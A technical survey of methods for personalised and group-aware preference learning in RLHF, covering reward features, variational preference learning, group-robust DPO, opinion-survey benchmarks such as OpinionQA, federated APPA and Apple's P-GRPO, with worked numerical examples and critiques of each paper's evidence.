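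Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and people's consistency with themselves. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9 on a standard reliability scale. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so the gap looks larger than it would for people.

One of the weaker methods put the user's number into the prompt as text. On P-SOUPS it didn't learn the different preferences, even with more training data. Systems that feed a group label to one shared network may have the same problem, although a label that describes the group may be easier to learn from than an arbitrary number.

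Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalisation damages a reward model's other abilities. They fine-tuned a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, on individual users' choices and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the artificial datasets but hardly changed after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries.

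This "personalization tax" can arise even if users don't want unsafe answers. The simulated personas differ in the expertise, detail and style they like, and a model can lose unrelated abilities when the new training data doesn't exercise them. The drop is also measured against the model before fine-tuning, so it may include losses that any further training on such data would cause. Dong and colleagues didn't train group models, but a developer who fine-tunes one model per group should run the same check on each, since models fine-tuned from a safe pooled model may not be safe.

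### Reward features: a few coefficients per person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reduce the personal part of a reward model to a short list of coefficients:

reward for person h = φ₁(x, y) · w₁(h) + φ₂(x, y) · w₂(h) + … + φ_d(x, y) · w_d(h)

This has the same structure as SharedRep-RLHF, with shared features φ, except that the weights w(h) belong to one person instead of a group and can be negative.

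Training has two stages. The first trains a language model with d outputs to compute the features and fits each annotator's weights at the same time, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss on all annotators' comparisons. Nobody has to name the features, and annotators don't have to explain their choices.

The second stage keeps the features fixed and adapts the model to a new user, who compares some pairs of responses. For each pair, the method records the user's choice and the d differences between the two responses' features. Logistic regression then finds the weights on these differences that best predict the choices. Someone who keeps choosing the shorter response gets a positive weight on a feature that tracks brevity. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

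Barreto and colleagues tested this with Gemma 1.1, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible users. The model never received these properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 features and 10 comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices. It adapted well with 30 comparisons and improved only slightly with more.

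The comparison with a pooled model depends heavily on how the researchers sample the users. When users are as likely to like each property as to dislike it, every user has an equally likely opposite, so no pooled model can average more than 50% accuracy. As users become more alike, the pooled model improves, while the personalised model's accuracy stays roughly the same.

Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to the user's 10 choices brought no gain. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between people don't capture how those people differ. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, greatly improved predictions by reweighting the features of an ordinary reward model. The result probably depends on which tastes are tested, because a pooled reward model is more likely to represent humour or scientific rigour, which Luo and colleagues tested,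 than the number of adverbs.

Two large language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the same 10 choices in the prompt, though current models might do better.

A second experiment used reward models as the users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Each was trained on human comparisons, so it roughly represents the group of people who made them. The experiment held out one reward model at a time, then adapted to it using 50 comparisons. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, but only after Barreto and colleagues had removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority. They expect a larger advantage with real users, whose differences wouldn't have been averaged away. The advantage could also be smaller, because real users are less consistent than reward models.

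They also work out how to spend a fixed annotation budget. For m annotators with n comparisons each, the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over all users is, with high probability, at most roughly

√[2g · (V_within/n + V_between)/m]

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. The factor g depends on the confidence required. Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and the budget covers 10,000 comparisons. Using 1,000 people with 10 comparisons each gives a bound about 8.5 times smaller than using 10 people with 1,000 each, because more data from the same people can't remove the error from asking too few people.

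By this bound, the best design would take one comparison from each of 10,000 people. But no one's weights could be learned from a single comparison, so personal models need many annotators and several comparisons from each. Community Alignment is closer to this than the Reddit experiments, which had thousands of comparisons from five or ten workers.

### Variational preference learning: a hidden vector from a few answers

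Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a second network, the encoder, to turn a few of a user's choices into a hidden vector z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so nothing has to be fitted for a new user.

Each training step uses one choice to predict and several other choices by the same person. A language model first converts every prompt and response into a list of numbers. The encoder processes the other choices, combines them and outputs a normal distribution over z, with a mean and a spread. The method draws a value of z from this distribution, and the reward model uses it to score the two responses in the remaining pair. Both networks are trained to minimise

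loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + KL(distribution of z given the choices ‖ prior distribution of z)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with z as an extra input. The second keeps the distribution of z close to a fixed prior, which makes the encoder less likely to store details that don't help prediction. When the model is in use, a new user answers a few questions and the encoder produces their vector without further training. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a short survey of two to eight questions.

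The spread of the distribution shows how much uncertainty about a user remains, which helps in choosing the next question. In simulated control tasks, picking the most informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues also had trouble comparing scores across reward models. Rewards for different values of z were on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. In some experiments they replaced the reward with the average probability that the user would prefer an outcome to others in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1. A group-wise system could do the same with each group's reward model, although a group with less consistent choices would still have scores closer to 0.5.

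For language, they tested the reward models' predictions:

| Simulated users | Language model | Pooled | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, ranking pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.27% | 100% |
| 2, wanting helpfulness or honesty | GPT-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% |
| 2, wanting helpfulness or honesty | Llama 2, 7B | 47.17% | 76.41% |
| 4, each wanting a different quality | GPT-2 | 53.48% | 61.49% |

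Much of the large gain in the second and third rows comes from how the test was designed. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two users, the two disagree on every remaining pair, so a pooled model can be right about only one of them on each pair. The pooled model would do better in ordinary use, where people often agree. With four users, some of whom agree on many pairs, the gain shrinks to 8 points.

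These tests also provide more evidence about groups than about individuals. The simulated users belong to only two or four types, and a chart of the hidden vectors shows a separate cluster for each type. A few answers were enough to identify a user's type. A group-wise system could use the same kind of encoder to place new users in learned groups.

Reward features did about as well as variational preference learning in a comparison by Barreto and colleagues, with 61.61% against the 61.49% in the table. The comparison was a reconstruction of the original test and covered only users seen in training. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, variational preference learning did clearly worse than separate individual models on both artificial datasets, where each user had plenty of data. Its advantage is that it needs few answers. But its encoder learns from the users in its training data, so it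 will probably do worse on someone unlike any of them, whereas logistic regression can give that person an unusual set of weights.

Dong and colleagues also tested methods on new users with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons each. Group Preference Optimization, which learns to predict choices from a few examples, came close to individual models trained on about 100,000 comparisons. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using a pooled model. This is a crude way to assign someone to a group, and there were only a handful of existing users to choose from. The result suggests that using the most similar user's model isn't enough if that user's preferences aren't close to the new user's.

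### Do declared groups stereotype their members?

A policy that answers people according to their religion or country treats them as typical members of that group, which many won't be. This objection is stronger for RLHF than for an opinion poll, because training exaggerates the group's lean.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer reply 1. If the reference model gives each reply half the time and the KL weight is 0.1, the optimal policy gives reply 1 to 98% of the first group and 2% of the second. A 20-point difference in the groups' preferences becomes a difference of about 97 points in how often they get reply 1.

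An alternative is to group people by their choices, so that a religious person who prefers secular answers joins others who do the same. This avoids assuming that an attribute determines taste, but a cluster can also misrepresent its members. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a hidden component can predict choices well without corresponding to any stable value or community. They recommend checking whether clusters reappear when the data is resampled, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add information beyond simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. Naming a cluster "traditional users", for example, requires consulting its members, because the name may bring back the stereotype.

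Another option is to let groups overlap. A 30-year-old Catholic woman in Brazil then doesn't have to be represented by just one of those attributes, and developers can check how well a system serves her as a member of each group. But the groups' preferences can't be averaged by size, because people who belong to several groups would be counted several times. Dividing everyone by their exact combination of attributes avoids the double counting but leaves few people in each group. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which pulls estimates for small groups towards those for larger ones, as long as the developer states the assumptions behind it.

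The third reply is to measure the stereotyping. If a model gives group members a 60% chance of preferring reply 1, about 60% of them should prefer it when asked. This is calibration within the group, and it has to be checked separately for each group. Wu and Bodhwani also propose measuring whether a label moves the model towards the group's real answers or just away from its default:

improvement = distance from the group's answers without the label − distance with the label

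In the example, the reference model gives reply 1 half the time, which is 10 percentage points from the first group's 60%. The group-conditioned policy is 38 points away, an improvement of −28 points. The label made the model represent the group less accurately, even though it moved the model in the right direction. Questions on which groups agree are also a useful test, because the label should not change the model's answers to them.

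Even a reward model perfectly calibrated for the group can't identify which members are in the other 40%. That takes information about the person beyond the label, and judging by the methods above, about ten answers can often provide it.

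## Opinion surveys: three methods for declared groups

To find out whether a model represents a country or an age group, a developer needs data on what the group's members think, and pollsters already collect such data. Their surveys reach thousands of people, record each respondent's attributes and weight the answers to match the population. Anyone can reuse the results, which helps developers who can't afford annotators from 60 groups. Three methods for declared groups use the same two survey datasets, but they have very different requirements for adding a group later.

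### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA covers the United States. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. For each question, they computed the share of people who chose each option, both overall and within 60 demographic groups. They tested prompting on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, including Republicans, Hindus and people without a high school diploma. Later work often uses the same subset.

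Most of the options have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the similarity score treats a near miss as better than a distant one. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the shares in one distribution would have to move along the scale to match the other:

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1), averaged over questions

A score of 1 is a perfect match, but low scores are rare. For example, if a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, even though it uses no information about the group.

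GlobalOpinionQA does the same for countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built it from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. Many of the answer options have no natural order, so the score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the share of answers each option receives.

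Both teams tried the cheapest method first, which is to name the group in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using the best of three phrasings for each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the named group, but the models still represented some groups better than others. (These are old models, and current ones may respond better to such prompts.)

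Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt brought an Anthropic model's answers closer to that country's opinions overall, but some answers were caricatures. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians call it unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian would, so its error on this option grew from about 30 points to about 43.

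### From a poll answer to a preference

A survey contains no prompts with two competing responses, so each method has to convert the answers into that form. The simplest conversion treats the question as the prompt and the options as responses. The group's most popular option becomes the preferred response, and a random other option becomes the rejected one.

This discards the size of the majority. Suppose a country splits 40%, 35% and 25% over three options. If its members follow the Bradley-Terry model, a random member prefers the first option to the second with probability 40/75, or 53%. In the converted data, the first option wins every time. The data therefore already contain the exaggeration that a small KL weight causes in training. Keeping the shares themselves as the target avoids this, though training a policy on them can still introduce it.

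The shares are also estimates. If 1,000 members of a group answered a question, a share near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With 100 members, the standard error is 5 points, which could easily be as large as the difference between two groups. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including this uncertainty in the evaluation instead of treating each percentage as exact.

A larger problem is that survey answers show what people believe, not what they want to read in a long response from an assistant. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage may still want a neutral summary of the law, and two people with the same opinion may disagree about whether an answer is too long, too blunt or too technical. Surveys don't cover these qualities, which account for much of the disagreement in the earlier experiments.

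Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether alignment measured on multiple-choice questions also appears in open-ended text. Durmus and colleagues advise interpreting the results cautiously because these surveys were not designed to evaluate language models. In the experiments below, the trained models pick a letter, predict percentages or rank options, but none writes open-ended text for a member of a group.

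### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt DPO to pay more attention to groups that the policy fits badly. (The method has the same initials as Group Relative Policy Optimization but no connection to it.) The objective is

minimise over π: the highest value of L(g) over all groups g

where L(g) is the ordinary DPO loss on group g's comparisons. The same objective can be written as a game between two players:

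minimise over π, maximise over α: α(1) · L(1) + … + α(K) · L(K)

The weights α are never negative and add up to one. One player adjusts the policy to reduce the weighted loss, and the other moves weight towards the groups with the highest loss. If the policy were held fixed, all the weight would end up on the group with the highest loss.

This resembles the max-min objective of MaxMin-RLHF, but the policy here is conditioned on the group, which is named in each prompt. In principle, a sufficiently flexible policy could therefore minimise every group's loss at once, and the weights would make no difference.

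Ramesh and colleagues prove that the policy with the best worst-group reward, after the KL penalty, is the same policy that standard RLHF would find. Applying the max-min rule to the reinforcement learning step therefore gains nothing, so they apply it to the loss on the comparisons instead. The group weights matter there because real networks have limited capacity, data and training time, and so fit some groups worse than others.

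Each round of training has three steps.

1. Pick a group with probability proportional to its amount of data, take one of its comparisons and compute the loss on it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss · N/N(g)), where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N(g) is the group's own number. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update the policy with the usual DPO gradient for that comparison, multiplied by α(g) · N/N(g).

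The factor N/N(g) corrects for group size. If one group has 800 comparisons and another has 200, the algorithm picks the smaller group a quarter as often but weights each of its comparisons four times as heavily.

The weights depend on accumulated losses, so a lasting difference in loss between groups has a growing effect. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. After 10 rounds, the group with the higher loss has about 73% of the weight on average, and after 50 rounds it has over 99%. In real training, the extra weight should lower that group's loss and slow the shift.

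A group whose members disagree can have a high loss even when it is well served. If the members of one group choose a reply 60% of the time, even a perfect model of them has a loss of 0.67. For a group that chooses it 90% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.33. With comparisons from individual people, the algorithm could keep adding weight to the first group even when there is nothing left to learn about it. This problem doesn't show up in the converted survey data, because each country's most popular option always wins.

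Ramesh and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DPO only on artificial data. Two groups shared a policy with four adjustable weights, and the training set had 300 comparisons. In the main test, one group had four times as much data as the other, and the groups also differed in how hard their preferences were to learn. The robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a lower worst-group reward error than DPO. Reward error is the reward a group loses when the policy's top-ranked action isn't the group's true favourite. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values, so the exact size of the gain isn't clear.

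Importance sampling, a simpler method, gives each comparison a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. It performed nearly as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size. It can't help when the groups have equal amounts of data but one is harder to learn, because every comparison then gets the same weight.

The experiment with real survey data used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and responses from five countries in GlobalOpinionQA. Ramesh and colleagues replaced DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO keeps rewarding a larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which can make the KL penalty ineffective when the same response always wins. IPO instead penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target. The experiment therefore compared IPO with its robust version.

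The robust version had a lower loss for the worst group and ordered more of that group's pairs correctly. It also narrowed the differences in loss between countries. These results, averaged over five runs, again appear only as charts.

| Country | Questions | Held out for testing (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | about 57 |
| Egypt | 570 | about 57 |
| India | 376 | about 38 |
| China | 309 | about 31 |
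| Japan | 712 | about 71 |

The worst-served groups were the second and fifth. If the numbering follows the order in the paper, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has more data than any other country, so a shortage of data can't explain its result, and weighting by size would have made it worse off. Ramesh and colleagues trace the gap to the original model, which was less accurate for these two groups before preference training started. This is the best argument for weights that respond to losses, since nobody could have chosen the right weights from the size of the data.

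The test sets are small, however. An accuracy of 75% on 71 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The country experiment also has no importance-sampling baseline.

Lower loss doesn't guarantee better choices either. In another version of the artificial problem, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Robust DPO still had the lowest reward error of all the methods in that test.

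Ramesh and colleagues offer a dial, χ, for developers who find the max-min rule too strict:

loss = (1 − χ) · average over groups + χ · worst group

On the artificial data, raising χ from 0 to 1 steadily lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss. According to the paper, the right setting depends on the application, and the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

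Ramesh and colleagues' convergence proof applies when training changes only the last layer of the network. In that case, the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. A very small group slows convergence because its rare comparisons get very large weights, which make the updates unstable. Sampling every group equally often has a better theoretical bound, but they found the version above more stable in practice.

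### Group Preference Optimization

Training on every group's data does not help a group that arrives later. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a predictor that infers a new group's preferences from a few of its answers. The language model stays unchanged and only converts each question and answer option into a list of numbers, x, by averaging its internal representations of all the words.

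The predictor is a small transformer with six layers. It receives examples from one group, each consisting of an option x and the share y of the group that chose it. It also receives options from new questions without their shares, and its output is a prediction for each missing share:

(x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), x_(m+1), …, x_n → predicted y_(m+1), …, y_n

A final step makes the predicted shares for each question add up to one.

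Training repeats the task the predictor will later perform. The algorithm picks a training group at random and sets how many examples to reveal. It splits the group's answers into examples and targets, keeping all the options of a question in the same set, and adjusts the transformer to assign a higher probability to the true shares. Over many groups, the transformer learns how an answer on one subject relates to answers on others. If groups that worry about climate change also tend to favour stricter gun laws, a new group's answer on climate helps predict its answer on guns.

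Zhao and colleagues adapted the standard transformer to this task in two ways. They removed the signals that mark position, because the order of the examples carries no meaning. They also let each target draw only on the examples, so the targets can't influence each other. An ordinary left-to-right transformer scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

The main tests used 22 groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. Zhao and colleagues trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest. Each test group supplied 15 example questions when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B and 20 when it was Llama 2 13B, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The comparison covered several alternatives:

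| Method | What it does with a new group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the group | Adds a description to the prompt | Small gains |
| Examples in the prompt | Adds the group's answers to the prompt | Worse than the unprompted model on OpinionQA |
| Fine-tuning per group | Trains the language model on the examples | Better than prompting |
| Reward model per group | Trains a reward model on the examples | Worse than fine-tuning per group |
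| In-context fine-tuning | Trains the language model on other groups to use such examples | Closest competitor on OpinionQA |
| Group Preference Optimization | Feeds the examples to the small transformer | Best |

The small transformer beat the next-best method by an average of 7.1% on OpinionQA and 8.4% on GlobalOpinionQA. In-context fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long to train as the transformer. Fewer than 10 examples were enough to improve the score for Nigeria.

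The poor result for separate reward models matters for group-wise RLHF in general. Zhao and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is unsurprising with 15 or 20 examples. The remedy is to learn from other groups, as SharedRep-RLHF does.

On OpinionQA with Alpaca-7B, training on more groups raised the alignment score from 0.920 with 40% of the groups to 0.946 with 80%. Adding a description of the group to the transformer's input, which already included the group's answers, lowered these scores to 0.900 and 0.926. The transformer had seen at most 18 groups, so it had little chance to learn what a word like "Hindu" implies about opinions.

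The comparison leaves out a simple baseline that predicts the average of other groups' answers to each question and ignores the new group's examples. This baseline could score well on its own. The groups all answer the same survey questions, and Zhao and colleagues describe no questions held out of training, so the transformer may have learned how other groups answered the test questions. In-context fine-tuning had the same advantage, but prompting and the per-group methods didn't. The score for Nigeria rose as examples were added, which shows that the examples do contribute something.

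Collecting "a few examples" also takes more work than it seems, because each example is the distribution of a whole group's answers to a question. Polling 400 members of a new group on 15 questions takes 6,000 individual answers, and each share near 50% still has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Collecting that many answers is much easier in a country that Pew already surveys than among the members of a small profession.

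The method can also treat one person as a group. Zhao and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys, with 30 answers from each person. They trained on 40% of the people and, for each of the others, used 12 answers to predict the remaining 18. The small transformer was the most accurate method in this test too.

The predictor alone doesn't change what a language model writes. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to use it with full responses but tested neither. The predictor could compare every pair among several responses from the language model and pick the one that wins most often. Or it could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, this method adapted well to new users, which suggests that it can learn from judgements of responses as well as from polls.

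### APPA: joint training without sharing the data

The first two methods collect every group's answers in one place. Hospitals, companies and governments may not be willing or allowed to share theirs. In federated training, each participant keeps its data and exchanges only model updates or results with a central server.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses this approach to train one policy for several groups. Each group is a participant with its own survey answers. Most countries answered only some of the questions, so the system predicts the missing answers with PluralLLM, a federated version of the predictor in Group Preference Optimization. Each group trains a copy of the predictor on its own answers and sends the updated parameters to the server, which averages them and returns the result. The predictor stays fixed after this training.

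Training the policy then repeats the following steps:

1. The server has the policy answer a batch of questions and sends the answers to every group.
2. Each group gives the predictor a few of its own survey answers as examples, obtains its predicted preferences and scores the policy's answers against them.
3. The groups return only the scores. The server combines them into one reward and updates the policy with PPO.

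*APPA*'s contribution is the rule for combining the scores. The server keeps a running history h(g) of each group's average score and updates it after every round:

new h(g) = 0.8 · old h(g) + 0.2 · the group's average score in this round

It converts the histories into weights that add up to one, with more weight for groups that have done badly:

α(g) is proportional to exp((1 − h(g))/0.1)

If two groups have histories of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27% and 73%. Unlike in the max-min rule, the better-served group still counts. The combined reward is

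reward = log[ average over groups of exp(α(g) · score(g)) ]

For scores between 0 and 1, this rule behaves much like a weighted average. It adapts the family of rules from Park and colleagues but uses positive exponents, which in the original family favour unequal results. The effect is tiny here, since with equal weights, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 give a reward of 0.305, while two scores of 0.6 give 0.300. Nearly all the protection for a badly served group therefore has to come from its weight.

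The server also drops the weights when the scores are already similar. It computes a fairness index, which is 1 when all groups have the same score, and uses a plain average if the index reaches 0.99. Groups with noticeably different scores can reach that threshold. If two groups score 0.88 and 0.73 on every question, the index is 0.991, so the server would weight their scores equally, although the formula above would give the second group 82% of the weight.

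Srewa and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on both survey datasets. In one task the model assigns a percentage to each option, and in the other it ranks the options. The prompt refers to "a typical group" without naming one, so all groups get the same answer. Before reinforcement learning, they used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to give the most common answer across all groups.

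The next table shows the results for percentages on GlobalOpinionQA, where 1 is a perfect match. "Average" and "minimum" are simpler rules that use the groups' mean score and lowest score, respectively, as the reward.

| Model | Average rule: all groups | Average rule: worst group | Minimum rule: all groups | Minimum rule: worst group | APPA: all groups | APPA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
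| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.808 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.801 | 0.848 | 0.834 |

APPA has the highest average score and the highest worst-group score in every row. Its lead on the average is odd, because the average rule trains the policy directly for that score, and a rule that favours struggling groups shouldn't beat it. With Qwen, the average rule ended slightly below the untrained model's 0.730, so that run probably failed. Some of APPA's lead may come from how well each training run went, and the tables give no margins of error that would help to settle this.

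The improvement of "up to 28%" in the abstract comes from ranking options on GlobalOpinionQA with Gemma, where the worst group scored 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with the average rule. The worst group scored 0.434 with the untrained model, so most of the difference comes from the average rule lowering the score. APPA raised it by about 6%.

On OpinionQA the results are mixed. For percentages, APPA was best with Gemma and Llama, while with Qwen the minimum rule had a higher average score, 0.823 against 0.780. For rankings, the worst group's scores were:

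| Model | Majority answers only | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |

The first column shows the models after supervised fine-tuning, before training used any group's scores. For two of the three models, no rule for combining rewards improved the worst-group score over this baseline. APPA never had the best worst-group score in this test, although it had the best average with Qwen and Llama.

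The fairness index is less informative than the scores. Under the average rule on GlobalOpinionQA, it is 0.9695, 0.9694 and 0.9693 for the three models, although their average scores range from 0.726 to 0.839. It is hard to see why models with such different scores should have almost the same degree of inequality between groups.

All these scores measure agreement with PluralLLM's predictions, because Srewa and colleagues use those predictions as the targets in both training and testing. If PluralLLM is wrong about Egypt, a policy that learns the error still scores as if it were right. Scoring the final policies against the real survey answers, where these exist, would show how much such errors affect the results.

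The privacy protection is also limited, because the scores can reveal a group's overall opinion even though individual answers never leave the group. On a question with two options, the score for OpinionQA is 1 minus the difference between the policy's percentage and the group's. If the policy predicts 0% for the first option and the group returns a score of 0.45, the server can infer that the group's predicted figure is 55%. This is harmless for published polls, but it might not be if the group is a company's staff. The experiments used public data and ran each training job on a single machine, so they didn't test the arrangement between real organisations.

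### What a new group costs

| Method | What a new group supplies | What needs training | What the group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Comparisons, from about 300 to 700 questions in the country test | The policy, together with the other groups' data | Its own answers |
| Group Preference Optimization | Answer shares for 15 to 20 questions | Nothing | Its own predicted preferences |
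| APPA | A few local examples, and scores in every round | The shared policy | Influence on one answer for everyone |

A policy trained with Group Robust Preference Optimization would accept the name of a new country without retraining, since the group is just text in the prompt. But it would rely only on the original model's associations with that name, which is how the caricature of Russian opinion arose. Retraining to include the new country also affects the existing groups, because the algorithm takes weight away from them if the new group is hard to fit. A developer would have to check all of them again.

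Group Preference Optimization takes by far the least computation to add a new group, and adding one leaves the other groups' results unchanged. It takes more computation when the system has to write responses. Picking the best of ten means generating all ten and comparing 45 pairs for each request. Using the predictor as a reward avoids this but requires training a policy again.

In APPA, a new group can probably start scoring right away, because the predictor needs only examples. But the policy needs more rounds of training before those scores change anything, and the group has to be available throughout. Even then, its members see the same answers as everyone else. A group with unusual opinions may do better with its own predictor than with a small influence on a shared policy.

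Only Zhao et al. tested their predictor on groups that were absent from training. Ramesh et al. and Srewa et al. tested new questions on groups already included in training, so they did not measure how well their methods work for a group added later. None of the three methods guarantees a minimum result for each group. A developer could combine them by using the small predictor for a new group straight away, then adding that group to the policy's training once enough of its members have answered.

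## Personalized GRPO: training one model on rewards that differ between groups

The majority can end up better served even when every group has an accurate reward model and the policy is given each user's group. The majority supplies more of the training prompts, so it accounts for more of the updates unless the developer uses the max-min objective. One group's rewards may also be on a different scale from another's, or harder for the policy to increase.

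*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward can be hard to increase even when the reward model is accurate. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses, but training also depends on how far apart it scores the responses that the policy is likely to write. The paper proves that as the variance of those scores approaches zero, the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows without limit.

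They tested this on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave likely responses similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models with variances of up to 0.63. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another. Razin and colleagues didn't study groups, but their results imply that if the starting model rarely writes the kind of answer a minority likes, that minority's reward model will give most responses similar scores, however accurate it is.

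### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

From the rewards of the answers sampled for a prompt, GRPO computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the sampled answers) / standard deviation of those rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.163, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from their scores.

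In March 2026, researchers at Apple proposed a change to this rule in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. Their method, P-GRPO, compares each reward with all the rewards that the user's cluster has received so far in training:

advantage = (reward − cluster's past mean) / cluster's past standard deviation

The algorithm stores only a count and two running statistics for each cluster. Until a cluster has enough history, the algorithm uses statistics from the current batch. It trains only one policy, and in most of the experiments the policy's prompt includes information about the user.

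Suppose cluster A's past rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and cluster B's have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The policy writes three answers for one user from each cluster. The table shows the advantages under both rules, and what they would be if the algorithm normalised all six rewards together.

| Cluster | Reward | All six together | GRPO | P-GRPO |
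|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.42 | −1.22 | −1.00 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.68 | −1.22 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.84 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

Normalising all six together would encourage A's worst answer and give B's best answer no encouragement. The Apple paper's overview diagram attributes this problem to GRPO, but the paper's formula uses only the answers to one user's prompt. Normalising within that set already removes any constant difference between clusters, and here it gives A and B identical advantages. The problem would affect software that normalises rewards across a whole batch of users.

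The real difference between GRPO and P-GRPO is smaller. B's three answers average 0.4, which is better than the cluster's past mean of 0.3, so P-GRPO raises all three advantages by 0.5. The effect of raising them equally mostly cancels out over many samples, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. The divisor has a more lasting effect. Suppose another prompt from cluster B gets rewards of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. GRPO turns these into −1.22, 0 and 1.22 again, while P-GRPO turns them into −0.05, 0 and 0.05.

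P-GRPO therefore gives less weight to prompts whose answers get similar rewards. That seems sensible if the reward model is noisy, but it could help just as much in a system with only one group of users. A cluster whose rewards are always close together still gets full-sized advantages, because P-GRPO divides by that cluster's own small spread.

The paper's numerical example doesn't distinguish between the two rules either. It has pass-or-fail rewards and three clusters whose answers pass 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO, the advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The paper presents this as an imbalance that P-GRPO corrects, but dividing by each cluster's own standard deviation gives the same three numbers.

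Neither rule corrects for cluster size. If 5% of the prompts come from cluster B, about 5% of the training signal does too.

### Film recommendations

The first experiment uses MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. The policy sees a user's age, gender, occupation and recent films, and must pick which of four films the user watched next. It earns a reward for the right answer and a small extra reward for the right format. The Apple team used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation rather than by their film choices.

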